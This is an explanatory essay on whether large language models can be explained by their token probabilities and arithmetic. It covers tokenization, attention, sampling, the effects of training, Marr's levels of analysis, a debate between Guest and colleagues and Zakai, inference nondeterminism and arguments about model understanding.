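# Can large language models be fully explained by their token probabilities and internal computation?

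## How a language model chooses each token, and three kinds of explanation

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it calculates how probable each item in a fixed vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these programs. The program's core is a neural network, a long chain of mostly simple arithmetic. An automatic training process sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them on very large amounts of text. Anyone who has the weights can write down every step of the calculation. Scholars disagree about whether doing so explains what the program does, and much of their disagreement is about what counts as an explanation.

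### From text to scores

The items in the vocabulary are tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and then replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The split looks odd because it is based on frequency, not grammar. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) applies this to the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", so it becomes "d" and the string becomes "dcddc". Then "dc" becomes "e", which leaves "ede". The string has shrunk from eight characters to three tokens, while the vocabulary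 has grown from three items to five. On web text, the same procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

A token's number is only a label, so the network first looks up a vector for it, a list of often thousands of numbers learned during training. This step is called embedding. The network then has one vector for each position in the text, along with some information about where that position is, and it passes all the vectors through a stack of blocks. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which each block has two parts.

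The first part, attention, moves information between positions. In the formulation that Baptista and colleagues give, the vector h at position k becomes

hₖ + Σₗ aₖₗ V hₗ, where aₖₗ = exp(⟨Q hₖ, K hₗ⟩) / Σⱼ exp(⟨Q hₖ, K hⱼ⟩).

Q, K and V are matrices of weights. The angle brackets stand for an inner product, a number that is large when two vectors point the same way. The network compares position k with each position l, turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and adds a mixture of the other vectors, in those proportions, to hₖ. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may at first carry features of both sports and animals. If "baseball" appeared earlier, the animal features may disappear after attention.

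The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result (for instance, setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by another matrix. Blocks also rescale the vectors to keep the numbers in a manageable range. The intermediate results of these calculations are called activations. They depend on the input, while the weights stay the same after training.

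After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

### From scores to a token

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula converts the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can set. At T = 1, the formula uses the logits unchanged. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding ten to all of them would not change any probability.

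Suppose that the input is "The capital of France is" and that the vocabulary has only five tokens, with logits of 5, 3, 2.5, 2 and 1. (Both the tokens and the logits are invented for the example.)

| Candidate | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | After a top-p limit of 0.9 | Probability, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| the | 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| a | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
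| located | 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Lyon | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0003 |

The logit for "Paris" is two points higher than the logit for "the", which makes "Paris" e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Halving the temperature doubles the gap and raises the ratio to e⁴, or about 55. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit.

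The fourth column shows a second adjustment. Before drawing a token, most systems discard the unlikely ones. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p, or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either way, the program then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again. With p set to 0.9, "Paris" and "the" reach only 0.88 together, so top-p also keeps "a" and discards the other two tokens. At temperature 0.5, "Paris" alone exceeds 0.9, so top-p keeps only that token. At temperature 2, the distribution is flat enough that four tokens remain. Top-k would keep the same number at every temperature, which Holtzman and colleagues consider a fault. Hundreds of continuations are reasonable in some contexts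 and only one in others, so no single value of k suits both.

Limiting the choice to a candidate set, whose size people choose, partly corrects for errors in the network's probability estimates. When Holtzman and colleagues drew from the full distribution of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, the text soon lost all connection with its beginning. They blamed the tail, tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability but together receive more probability than they should. Searching for the most probable continuation did no better, because the output repeated the same phrase over and over. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text.

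The program draws a token by generating a random number between 0 and 1. In the example with the 0.9 limit, a number below 0.82 selects "Paris", a number from 0.82 up to 0.93 selects "the", and a higher number selects "a". This draw is normally the only random step. The program then adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

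Since each token becomes part of the next input, choosing a different token can change all the text that follows. In *What Could the Model Have Said?*, a classroom exercise from the University of Southern California, students use a small model called TinyLlama to generate a sentence that begins "A university should". They then replace an early word with one of the other candidates and watch the model write a different sentence from that point. The handout concludes that such a sentence is coherent because of this chaining, in which each token is added to the next input, and that its coherence is not evidence of a plan. The exercise does not establish this, because it shows only the probabilities and not the activations that produced them.

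### What training does to the probabilities

Training sets the weights in stages. In pre-training, the network reads text from the web and other sources. For each position, the training program computes the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In the worked example, the loss would be 0.25 if the text went on with "Paris" and 4.25 if it went on with "Lyon". The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Baptista and colleagues show that minimising this loss is the same as bringing the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ideally, the network's probabilities would equal the frequencies with which each token follows a given text. After pre-training alone, the 0.78 for "Paris" estimates how likely a writer is to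 put "Paris" next.

Developers then train the model further on examples of helpful answers, and usually apply reinforcement learning after that. The model generates whole responses, a scoring system gives each one a reward (often a prediction of what human raters would prefer), and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward responses more probable. A penalty keeps the new distribution close to the old one. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The frequencies of web text remain a factor in this solution, but the reward reweights them.

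*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains the difference with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that estimates the distribution of outcomes should give heads a probability of 0.6, but a model rewarded for each correct guess should give it a probability of 1. Always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads in 60% of cases is right only 52% of the time. Both outputs are correct for their objectives, but the softmax probabilities mean different things. Even before reinforcement learning, the probabilities reflect what people write, which can differ from what is true. The paper cites, for example, a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green.

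Measurements on open models support this. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared Llama 2 and OLMo before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The tuned models predicted ordinary text worse on all nine collections tested, including chat dialogues, and further training on those collections did not close the gap. On text they had generated themselves, however, the tuned models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing as an effective number of options per token, which is the exponential of the average entropy. (The three surviving candidates in the worked example count as about 1.8 options by this measure.) In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuning cut this number by a factor of two to five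 overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. These models are old, and the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But the training objective causes the shift, and developers still train chat models with rewards.

Yang and colleagues also found that a base model's options narrow quickly if its output begins with a few words in the style of a chat assistant. They suspect that tuning mostly steers the model toward continuations it had already learned in pre-training. If they are right, the pre-training text still explains much of what a chat model produces, even though the chat model's probabilities no longer estimate how that text would continue.

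### Marr's three levels

To explain a language model's output, we could describe its task, its weights, or its arithmetic. Choosing among these is a version of an older question about brains, and most writers on the subject still start from the neuroscientist David Marr's answer. Marr held that we can study any system that processes information at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what a correct solution would be. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers how a physical device carries out those steps.

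A cash register shows how the levels differ. Its task is addition. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recall Marr's remark that this task follows from what shoppers expect of the register, for instance that the order of the items should not affect the total. The register can add the digits column by column from the right and carry, or it can count up one by one. Either algorithm can run on cogs or on a chip. A full and accurate account of the chip would still leave a reader to work out that the device is adding.

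Marr (1982), in *Vision*, made the same point about the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. He wrote that trying to understand it through the transistors of the computer that runs it is simply too difficult. By the 1970s physiologists had found single cells in the visual system that respond to edges or to hands. Marr shared the excitement over these findings but was later disappointed. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the opening chapter of the same book, he imagines the discovery of a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. We would learn that such a cell exists, but not why it exists or how the brain could build one from the cells found before. He added that anyone who really knew the answers should be able to program them on a computer.

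Language models are a somewhat difficult case for that last test. The program exists and runs, but nobody had to know the answers to write it, because the weights came from training. According to Keller and Eisenmann, engineers understand the hardware very well, the sequence of matrix multiplications is fully defined, and people chose the training objective. Yet researchers keep finding abilities that they did not predict from the objective, the data and the architecture.

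It is not obvious which level of Marr's scheme the network itself belongs to. Ku and colleagues place its artificial neurons and connections at the implementation level, along with the brain's neurons. But a network is also software, and the same weights can run on different kinds of chip, which suggests that the chip is the implementation and the network is more abstract. An earlier version of the scheme, in Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), has a place for both. It lists four levels, with an extra one between the algorithm and the hardware for the particular mechanisms an algorithm uses. The transformer's matrices fit well at this extra level, because any algorithm the model learns has to be carried out through them, but knowing how they work is not enough to identify that algorithm.

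### Three ways to explain one token

Suppose that in the worked example with the limit of 0.9, the random number was 0.40 and the program printed "Paris". There are at least three kinds of explanation for why it printed that token.

Recomputation explains an output by repeating every arithmetic step from the weights, the input and the random draws. In this example, the weights and input give "Paris" a logit of 5 and its nearest rival a logit of 3. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.78 and 0.11. The top-p rule then leaves three candidates and raises "Paris" to 0.82, and the model picks "Paris" because the random draw, 0.40, is less than 0.82. The chain is complete, and anyone with the weights can check it. For a model with 70 billion weights, computing the logits takes roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions per token. Recomputation can also show what would happen with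 a different input, but only by running the whole calculation again. The same sort of account exists for a network with random weights that prints gibberish, so having one does not distinguish a capable model from a useless one.

A statistical explanation accounts for an output by how probable such text is, given the training data and the training objective. People who write "The capital of France is" very often go on to write "Paris". Pre-training penalises a network for giving low probability to what people write, so a network with a low loss will favour "Paris". In a chat model, the reward for correct answers also favours it. This explanation does not mention attention or layers, and it would apply equally to a program with a different design that predicted the same text just as well. It belongs to Marr's computational level. It can also yield predictions that nobody would get from inspecting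 the arithmetic. Ku and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. A statistical explanation does not show how the network gets from the input to the answer.

An algorithmic explanation, if one can be found, fills that gap. It describes what the network represents and what steps it applies, in a form shorter than the weights, and it must predict new cases. A hypothetical explanation for "Paris" might go as follows. At the position of "France", the activations contain a feature, which is a pattern that stands for something identifiable, in this case the country. Attention copies this pattern to the final position, which already has a pattern for "capital city". A later feed-forward layer responds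 to the two together by raising the logit of "Paris". Researchers call a set of connected features that performs a task like this a circuit, and they call the search for features and circuits interpretability. To test the hypothesis, someone could replace the pattern for France with the pattern for Spain and leave everything else unchanged. "Madrid" should then become the most probable token. A network that had only memorized the whole phrase and its ending would give "Paris" the same probability of 0.78, but it would probably fail this test.

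*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sorts researchers' explanations more finely, along four axes: level of organization, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalization. The temporal axis shows a difference that Marr's levels do not. Recomputation and algorithmic explanation both concern a finished network as it runs, while a statistical explanation refers to the training that produced it.

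The three kinds of explanation also differ in how they handle unlikely outputs. If the random number had been 0.85 instead of 0.40, the program would have printed "the", and the answer might have continued with "city of Paris" or something else. The statistical explanation accounts for "the" having about a one-in-nine chance. A correct algorithmic explanation would show how the network computed a logit of 3 for it. Neither explains why the program printed "the" in this case, because the only reason is the random number. Recomputation is the only one of the three that includes it.

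## The case that the known mechanics already explain language models

One response to these distinctions is that people already understand language models well enough. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) give the fullest defence of this view in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint from Radboud University in the Netherlands. They start from mysterianism, the idea that humans cannot understand the mind. They consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to take the same attitude to a machine that engineers designed, whatever the idea's merits for minds.

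Guest and colleagues list three things that we know about artificial neural networks: their structure, because people designed and built it; their purpose; and the mathematical function that developers want a network to approximate, which pairs inputs with target outputs. In the worked example, the structure is the stack of attention and feed-forward layers, the purpose is to continue text, and the target function pairs "The capital of France is" with how often writers put each token next. They hold that experts understand computational systems even though every such system will behave in ways that we cannot predict or control.

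Alon Zakai (2026), whose fields are computer science and neuroscience, answered the preprint in a blog post that June. He accepts all three items but notes that they cover only two of Marr's levels and leave out the algorithmic one. Structure belongs to the implementation level, while purpose and target function belong to the computational level.

The preprint does mention Marr, in connection with the philosopher Leibniz's puzzle that someone walking around inside a thinking machine would see parts pushing on one another but never a perception. In a passage Zakai quotes, Guest and colleagues treat laws connecting Marr's levels as a case of the same puzzle, and they consider such laws impossible in principle for both engineered and biological systems. If they are right, it would be unfair to demand an algorithmic explanation before granting that anyone understands a language model. Zakai accepts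 the point for thoughts and feelings but not for algorithms. Marr's cash register example supports him, since an engineer can show how cogs carry out column-by-column addition.

### Whether people built the network

Some interpretability researchers dispute the first item on the list. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains that researchers don't know how to choose good weights in advance, so they start with random ones and let training adjust them.

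Guest and colleagues could answer that nobody chooses the coefficients of an ordinary statistical model either. A statistician picks a formula and a computer fits it to the data, but the result is not mysterious just because a procedure found the numbers. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on how closely a language model resembles an ordinary statistical model.

Another difficulty is that nobody can write down a language model's target function, as we can for a cash register, which should output the sum of the prices. The target is how often English writers would continue any given text with each token, and developers have only samples of that writing. The samples do not determine what the network should do with a text unlike any of them, and two networks that fit the samples equally well may continue such a text differently. Knowing which function developers wanted is therefore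 not enough to know which function the network learned.

### From one unit to many

The preprint's main comparison is with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Its formula is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wx + b))).

Suppose x is the number of hours a student revises and p is the probability of passing an exam. If fitting gives a weight w = 1 and a bias b = −3, three hours of revision give a probability of 0.5 and five hours give 0.88. A unit in a neural network does almost the same thing. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the total through a simple curve.

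The last step of a language model is itself a logistic regression, with many possible outcomes instead of two and the numbers in the final vector as its predictors. If "Paris" and "the" were the only two tokens available, the softmax would turn their logits of 5 and 3 into a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) for "Paris", which is again 0.88.

Guest and colleagues suggest that if we understand how one of these units works, we already have a mechanistic understanding of thousands of them. Nothing new enters the calculation as the network grows; each unit's output is part of another unit's input.

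Zakai replies that a group of units can do things that no single unit can. The smallest example is a task with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the right output is "yes" only if exactly one input is 1. A single unit outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. It must output "no" when both inputs are 0, so b cannot be positive. It must output "yes" when only one input is 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is then positive too, and because b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large. The unit therefore also outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1, which is wrong, and no choice of weights prevents this. Three units can do the task. One detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the third outputs "yes" if only the first condition holds.

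A network with enough units in at least two layers can approximate practically any function as closely as we like. If it also runs in a loop, as a chat model does when it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, it is Turing complete, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any procedure a computer can. Zakai uses this result to dispute another claim in the preprint, that neural networks "can only but provide correlations". A computer can check a mathematical proof, which is hard to describe as providing a correlation, and in principle a network can do the same.

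Zakai qualifies his claim with "in principle" because a particular network may be too small for a given algorithm, and nobody has shown that training searches the whole space of algorithms. He considers it a legitimate but unproven hypothesis that training produces only statistical shortcuts.

A supporter of this view could argue that the Turing completeness theorem helps their case, because it describes a property of networks that experts already understand. Laptops are also Turing complete, and they are not usually considered black boxes. However, understanding how a laptop works does not mean understanding every program it might run.

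*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a single neuron, biological or artificial, does nothing surprising, but that it is practically impossible to predict from the neuron which abilities will appear as a model grows. The paper quotes researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, who wrote in 2023 that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why it led to the behaviour they saw.

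Guest and colleagues are right that the arithmetic is the same as in a regression, but they have not shown that it gives the same understanding, because much of our understanding of an ordinary regression comes from knowing what the predictors are. In the exam example, a statistician chose hours of revision as the predictor, so everyone knows what w measures. In the last step of a language model, the predictors are activations that earlier layers produced, and nobody chose what they stand for, so we can know the complete formula and still not know what its terms mean.

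### The double pendulum

Guest and colleagues argue that a language model's output can be surprising even when its workings are understood, although people often take a surprising output as evidence that nobody understands the model. Their example is the double pendulum, a pendulum that hangs from the end of another. A short set of equations describes its motion, and physicists consider it understood. They still can't predict the motion for long, because a tiny difference in the starting position soon leads to a completely different path.

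We can understand how a system works and still fail to predict what it does, so a language model's surprising behavior alone does not make it mysterious.

Zakai agrees about the single double pendulum but denies that knowing the equations is always enough. Physicists knew a good deal about how individual particles move before they had statistical mechanics, which explains how very large collections of particles behave. He considers it uncontroversial that statistical mechanics improved their understanding. He also mentions the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed figure produced by applying z² + c repeatedly. The formula is short, but people still learned something when they first saw the picture.

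An adherent could accept all of this and still say that gases were never black boxes, because statistical mechanics worked out the consequences of a known mechanism. On this view, interpretability research does the same for networks. The two sides would then disagree mainly about a word. Zakai comes close to saying this, since he does not think the preprint's definition of "understanding" is wrong, only that scientists also use the term in other valid ways.

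But the comparison with the pendulum is imperfect. Physicists can explain why their predictions of its motion fail and estimate how soon, and they know that its total energy stays constant if there is no friction. It is hard to derive similar general statements from a language model's equations, such as what kinds of input the model will handle badly.

### The network as a database

In another passage that Zakai quotes, Guest and colleagues concede that what we do not understand is the data that a model stores, either exactly or in compressed form. They compare networks with databases, which they say only house data. If a library has paper documents and a digital copy that people can search with a query language, the documents are the interesting thing to study, not the paper or the query language. By analogy, somebody puzzled by what a language model writes should study the text it came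 from, and perhaps the world that the text describes.

Zakai agrees about the library but objects that people wrote the query language and have used it on many collections, whereas training produced whatever plays that role in a network. He also notes that the same data can produce different networks. Larger networks trained on the same chess games often play better than smaller ones, so the games alone cannot explain how well a network plays.

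The difference arises because a network has to compress its data and can do so in many ways. Zakai borrows an illustration from the writer Ted Chiang, who in 2023 called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. Suppose a file contains a million worked sums. A program could shrink the file by looking for repeated strings of digits. It could probably shrink it much further by working out the rules of arithmetic and storing a calculator, which would also give correct answers to sums that were never in the file. So even in the database view, we would still want to know whether the network contains something like the calculator or something like the repeated strings.

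The way a network compresses old cases also determines how it treats new ones. A chess network, for example, might reduce each position to a point total, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. This discards almost everything about the position, but it lets the network evaluate every possible board, including ones no one has ever played.

Zakai tried a case of this kind on Claude. He asked it to describe in one sentence a short scene from an invented fantasy novel, with a character called Crevyzik. The model correctly described a soldier urging Crevyzik to flee. The name is almost certainly absent from the training text, so the model cannot have looked up an answer about him. It may have treated the name as a variable in a grammatical structure. Zakai says this is only one possibility, and he cites mixed published evidence. Language models are fairly robust to changes in the names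 in a mathematical problem, but much less robust to changes in the numbers. We might expect the second finding from a system that relies heavily on familiar examples.

An adherent could reply that the rules of arithmetic are a regularity in the million sums, which anyone who studied the data thoroughly would find, so the data remain the real object of study. Zakai believes that the two perspectives are equivalent once we take compression into account, which concedes more to the adherent than it may appear. But the adherent also has to concede that the data contain countless regularities, and that we can't learn which ones a particular network has picked up by studying the data without examining the network.

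### Mystery and marketing

In the preprint, Guest and colleagues also try to explain why so many people believe that networks are mysterious. They argue that people use "understanding" not as a technical term but to tell a story in which artificial intelligence is strange and powerful, and that this story helps to sell the product.

Zakai agrees that some company leaders talk this way, and that some enthusiasts go from "we do not understand these models" to "they might be conscious". He thinks the mistake is in the inference, not the premise. A claim can help sales and still be true, so people's motives for repeating it do not settle whether anyone knows which algorithms a network uses.

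One of the preprint's examples is a description of AI models as digital minds that nobody, including their creators, can understand. Another is the statement that language models have become more capable and widely used, but that "we do not understand how they work". Only the first is mysterianism in the preprint's sense, since it denies that understanding is possible. The second describes the present state of research, and someone who believes it may still expect ordinary research to solve the problem.

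Robin K. Hill, in a blog post for *Communications of the ACM*, maintains that we know exactly how deep learning works and that it is a "white box". She traces the sense of mystery to a different mistake, expecting a network to have meaningful nodes. People look for a node for wet noses in a program that recognizes dogs, and are baffled when they cannot find one. Hill argues that people may themselves recognize dogs by their gait or the shape of the muzzle without realizing it. She adds that past societies explained personality by blood and bile, and that we would be amazed to find those in a network. She concludes that the search for meaningful nodes is misguided.

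Her warning against assuming that a network shares our concepts is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. Zakai cites research on AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, which found that its network had learned to compute things that human players also use, such as the values of the pieces and whether the queen can be captured. Researchers need to find out case by case whether a network uses familiar concepts.

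Three other works make narrower claims than the view that the mechanics explain everything, though readers sometimes count them as support for it. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as a system that "haphazardly" stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, using information about how they combine but without reference to meaning. In that passage, they worry that people read meaning into fluent text. Zakai finds the description useful and objects only to the word "haphazardly". We should not believe a model's statement that it had cereal for breakfast, whatever algorithm produced it. The paper's description does not explain that algorithm.

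In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) suggests that when we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. He advises us to keep this in mind and be slower to say that a model "knows" or "believes" something. He allows that training may have produced internal mechanisms that call for a higher-level description, so his advice is compatible with there being much left to discover.

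In *There is no such thing as conscious artificial intelligence*, Porębski and Figura (2025) argue that a model's statements about its own consciousness are not evidence of it, because the model's use of language is "strictly probabilistic". They also think that algorithms on graphics cards cannot be conscious without a complex biological substrate. Both claims are about consciousness, and neither explains how a model performs a task such as adding two numbers.

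### Whether the same input gives the same output

Recomputation depends on a premise that all of these writers could easily take for granted. One reader stated it in a reply to the preprint on an Italian mailing list: running the formulas again gives the same result, so there is no mystery and no black box. The reader thought "reproducibility" would be a better word than "understanding".

The premise is easiest to test at temperature zero, where the program makes no random draw. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New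 York City".

The variation begins with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰, then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Thinking Machines found that the same text can produce very slightly different logits mainly because the server processes it in batches of different sizes. A server groups requests from many users, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The routines that run the model split long sums into different pieces for different batch sizes. Many engineers had blamed graphics chips, which run many calculations in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time. But the routines normally add their numbers in the same order when they receive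 the same batch, and ordinary processors have the same problem.

To fix this, He and colleagues rewrote matrix multiplication, attention, and the step that rescales the vectors so that each adds its numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slowed the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of answers took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix, up from 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another team built on this work in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

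The premise is therefore strictly false for a typical online service, because the weights, the input and the random draws do not fix the output. A full recomputation also needs the order of the additions, which a user of a public chatbot cannot find out. This barely weakens Guest and colleagues' argument, since the variation came from ordinary arithmetic, and engineers who knew the mechanics traced the cause and removed it. It even fits their pendulum comparison, because a tiny rounding difference at one token changed the rest of the answer.

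The rounding could change the answer only because the two continuations were almost tied. One guess at a statistical reason for the near-tie is that Queens is part of New York City and people write both. He and colleagues could fix the additions without knowing what the network represents, and their repair does not explain how the network arrived at such similar scores.

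## The case that the mechanics leave the algorithm unexplained

Most critics of Guest and colleagues accept that engineers know the task and the arithmetic. But Ku and colleagues write that computer scientists have created systems they do not understand, and Keller and Eisenmann think that attempts to explain these systems' behaviour still fall far short of their goal. They find Marr's middle level, the algorithm, missing. Zakai illustrates the gap with a chess engine that people wrote line by line and that contains no neural network.

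### The chess engine

Suppose you want to beat a chess engine. You know its task is to take a position and return a good move, and you have its machine code, but you still don't know how many moves ahead it calculates. If it looks three moves ahead, you can prepare a threat that takes four moves to arrive, and it will miss it. If it only looks up stored positions, you can play unusual moves until it reaches a position it hasn't stored, and then it will blunder.

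A patient reader could find the engine's search depth in its machine code, but they would be using the code to learn a fact about the algorithm. You could also estimate the depth without reading the code, by giving the engine longer and longer puzzles, as people do with human players.

A supporter of Guest and colleagues might reply that you could win without knowing how far ahead the engine looks. With a copy of the engine, you could try moves, note its answers, and continue until you found a winning line. This is recomputation, and it would work if the engine always answered a position the same way. But you would have to search again whenever the game took a different course. If you knew that the engine looks three moves ahead, you would know what kind of trap to look for in any position.

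Zakai's second example is an app that estimates the carbohydrates and vitamins in a meal. The app may or may not use a database that experts check, and it might ignore the way some nutrients block the absorption of others. Someone with diabetes would want to know these things. Guest and colleagues could call them mere details, and Zakai partly agrees. He thinks that knowing a system's purpose and implementation is an important kind of understanding, but that understanding comes in degrees and these details add to it.

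The comparison is limited because somebody chose the engine's search depth. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, distinguishes designed systems from trained ones for this reason. Large programs often confuse their own designers, but someone could in principle recover the decisions behind them. Nobody made such decisions about a network's weights, and the training data do not determine which algorithm it learns. A network trained on the games of a player who always looks two moves ahead might learn to do the same, or it might memorize the games and play much worse in positions that did not appear in them.

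### The Redescription Fallacy

Many people draw conclusions about what a language model cannot do from a description of its arithmetic. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call this the Redescription Fallacy: arguing that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be described in humbler terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

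Let s be the system, D the low-level description and C the capacity. The argument is then:

1. D(s): the system fits the description.
2. Therefore ¬C(s): the system lacks the capacity.

The conclusion does not follow from the premise. It would follow if we added the claim that nothing fitting the description has the capacity, ∀x (D(x) → ¬C(x)). Millière and Buckner accept arguments of this kind when they include evidence for that claim.

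Such evidence sometimes exists. As proved earlier, no single unit can detect when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program that predicts each word from only the two words before it cannot match a pronoun to a name ten words back. If a transformer were literally "just matrix multiplication", a hundred layers could do no more than one, because multiplying by one matrix and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product. Transformers avoid this limit because attention and the feed-forward layers both include nonlinear steps.

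It is harder to find a claim about next-token prediction that would rule out understanding. Any passage's probability can be split into next-token probabilities, whatever process produced the passage, so in principle we could describe a human writer by a next-token distribution too. If fitting that description ruled out understanding, it would rule it out for human writers as well.

In the second part of their work, Millière and Buckner argue that a complete mathematical description of a language model, written as one enormous function, would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a specific context. "Useless" may be too strong, since anyone could compute the output from it, but the description would not show which parts of the calculation mattered to that output.

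### Whether a model understands

People who deny that language models understand anything often say that the models only do statistics. In the broad sense, statistics is any calculation that a network learned from data and that ends in probabilities. Every language model does this, but there is no good evidence that this rules out understanding. In the narrow sense, statistics means counting which words follow which, such as how often "dog" comes after "The best pet is a". A program that only did this would plausibly understand nothing, but somebody has to show that language models work this way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make the same objection in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Knowing that developers trained a network to predict the next token tells us little about how it does so.

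In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme version of the narrow reading. He imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that merely looks up its replies. A large team of researchers has already written a good reply to anything a questioner might type. The machine could hold a conversation as well as an adult, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. If so, behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence, and we need to know how a system produces its answers.

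Millière and Buckner take Blockhead seriously as an explanation for some of what GPT-4 did. Because networks can memorize millions of randomly labeled examples, which offer no principle to learn, they suggest treating memorization as the default hypothesis and looking for evidence against it. They conclude that language models also combine patterns in new ways, but this has to be shown for particular tasks.

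A better argument that models lack understanding starts from their failures. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use the analogy of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect that the student memorized the answers or cheated. Likewise, if a model fails on small variations of a task, we should be less confident that it has the ability we credited it with.

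The strength of this argument depends on whether the failure has another good explanation. For example, language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the network receives three numbers instead of ten letters. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues consider this closer to a problem of perception than of reasoning. People have predictable lapses too, and we do not conclude from them that people cannot understand questions. For instance, people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

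### Consciousness, in both directions

Porębski and Figura's argument against conscious AI includes the missing general claim, which is that nothing can be conscious without a complex biological substrate. This makes their argument valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute that claim. A complete account of a model's algorithm would not refute it, and it isn't supported by the model's "strictly probabilistic" use of language.

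Other people believe that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of. Zakai reads the philosopher Daniel Dennett this way. On that view, we cannot rule out that language models are conscious if we don't know their algorithm. This is the most defensible way to argue from "we do not understand language models" to "they may be conscious", although Zakai does not find Dennett's position very convincing.

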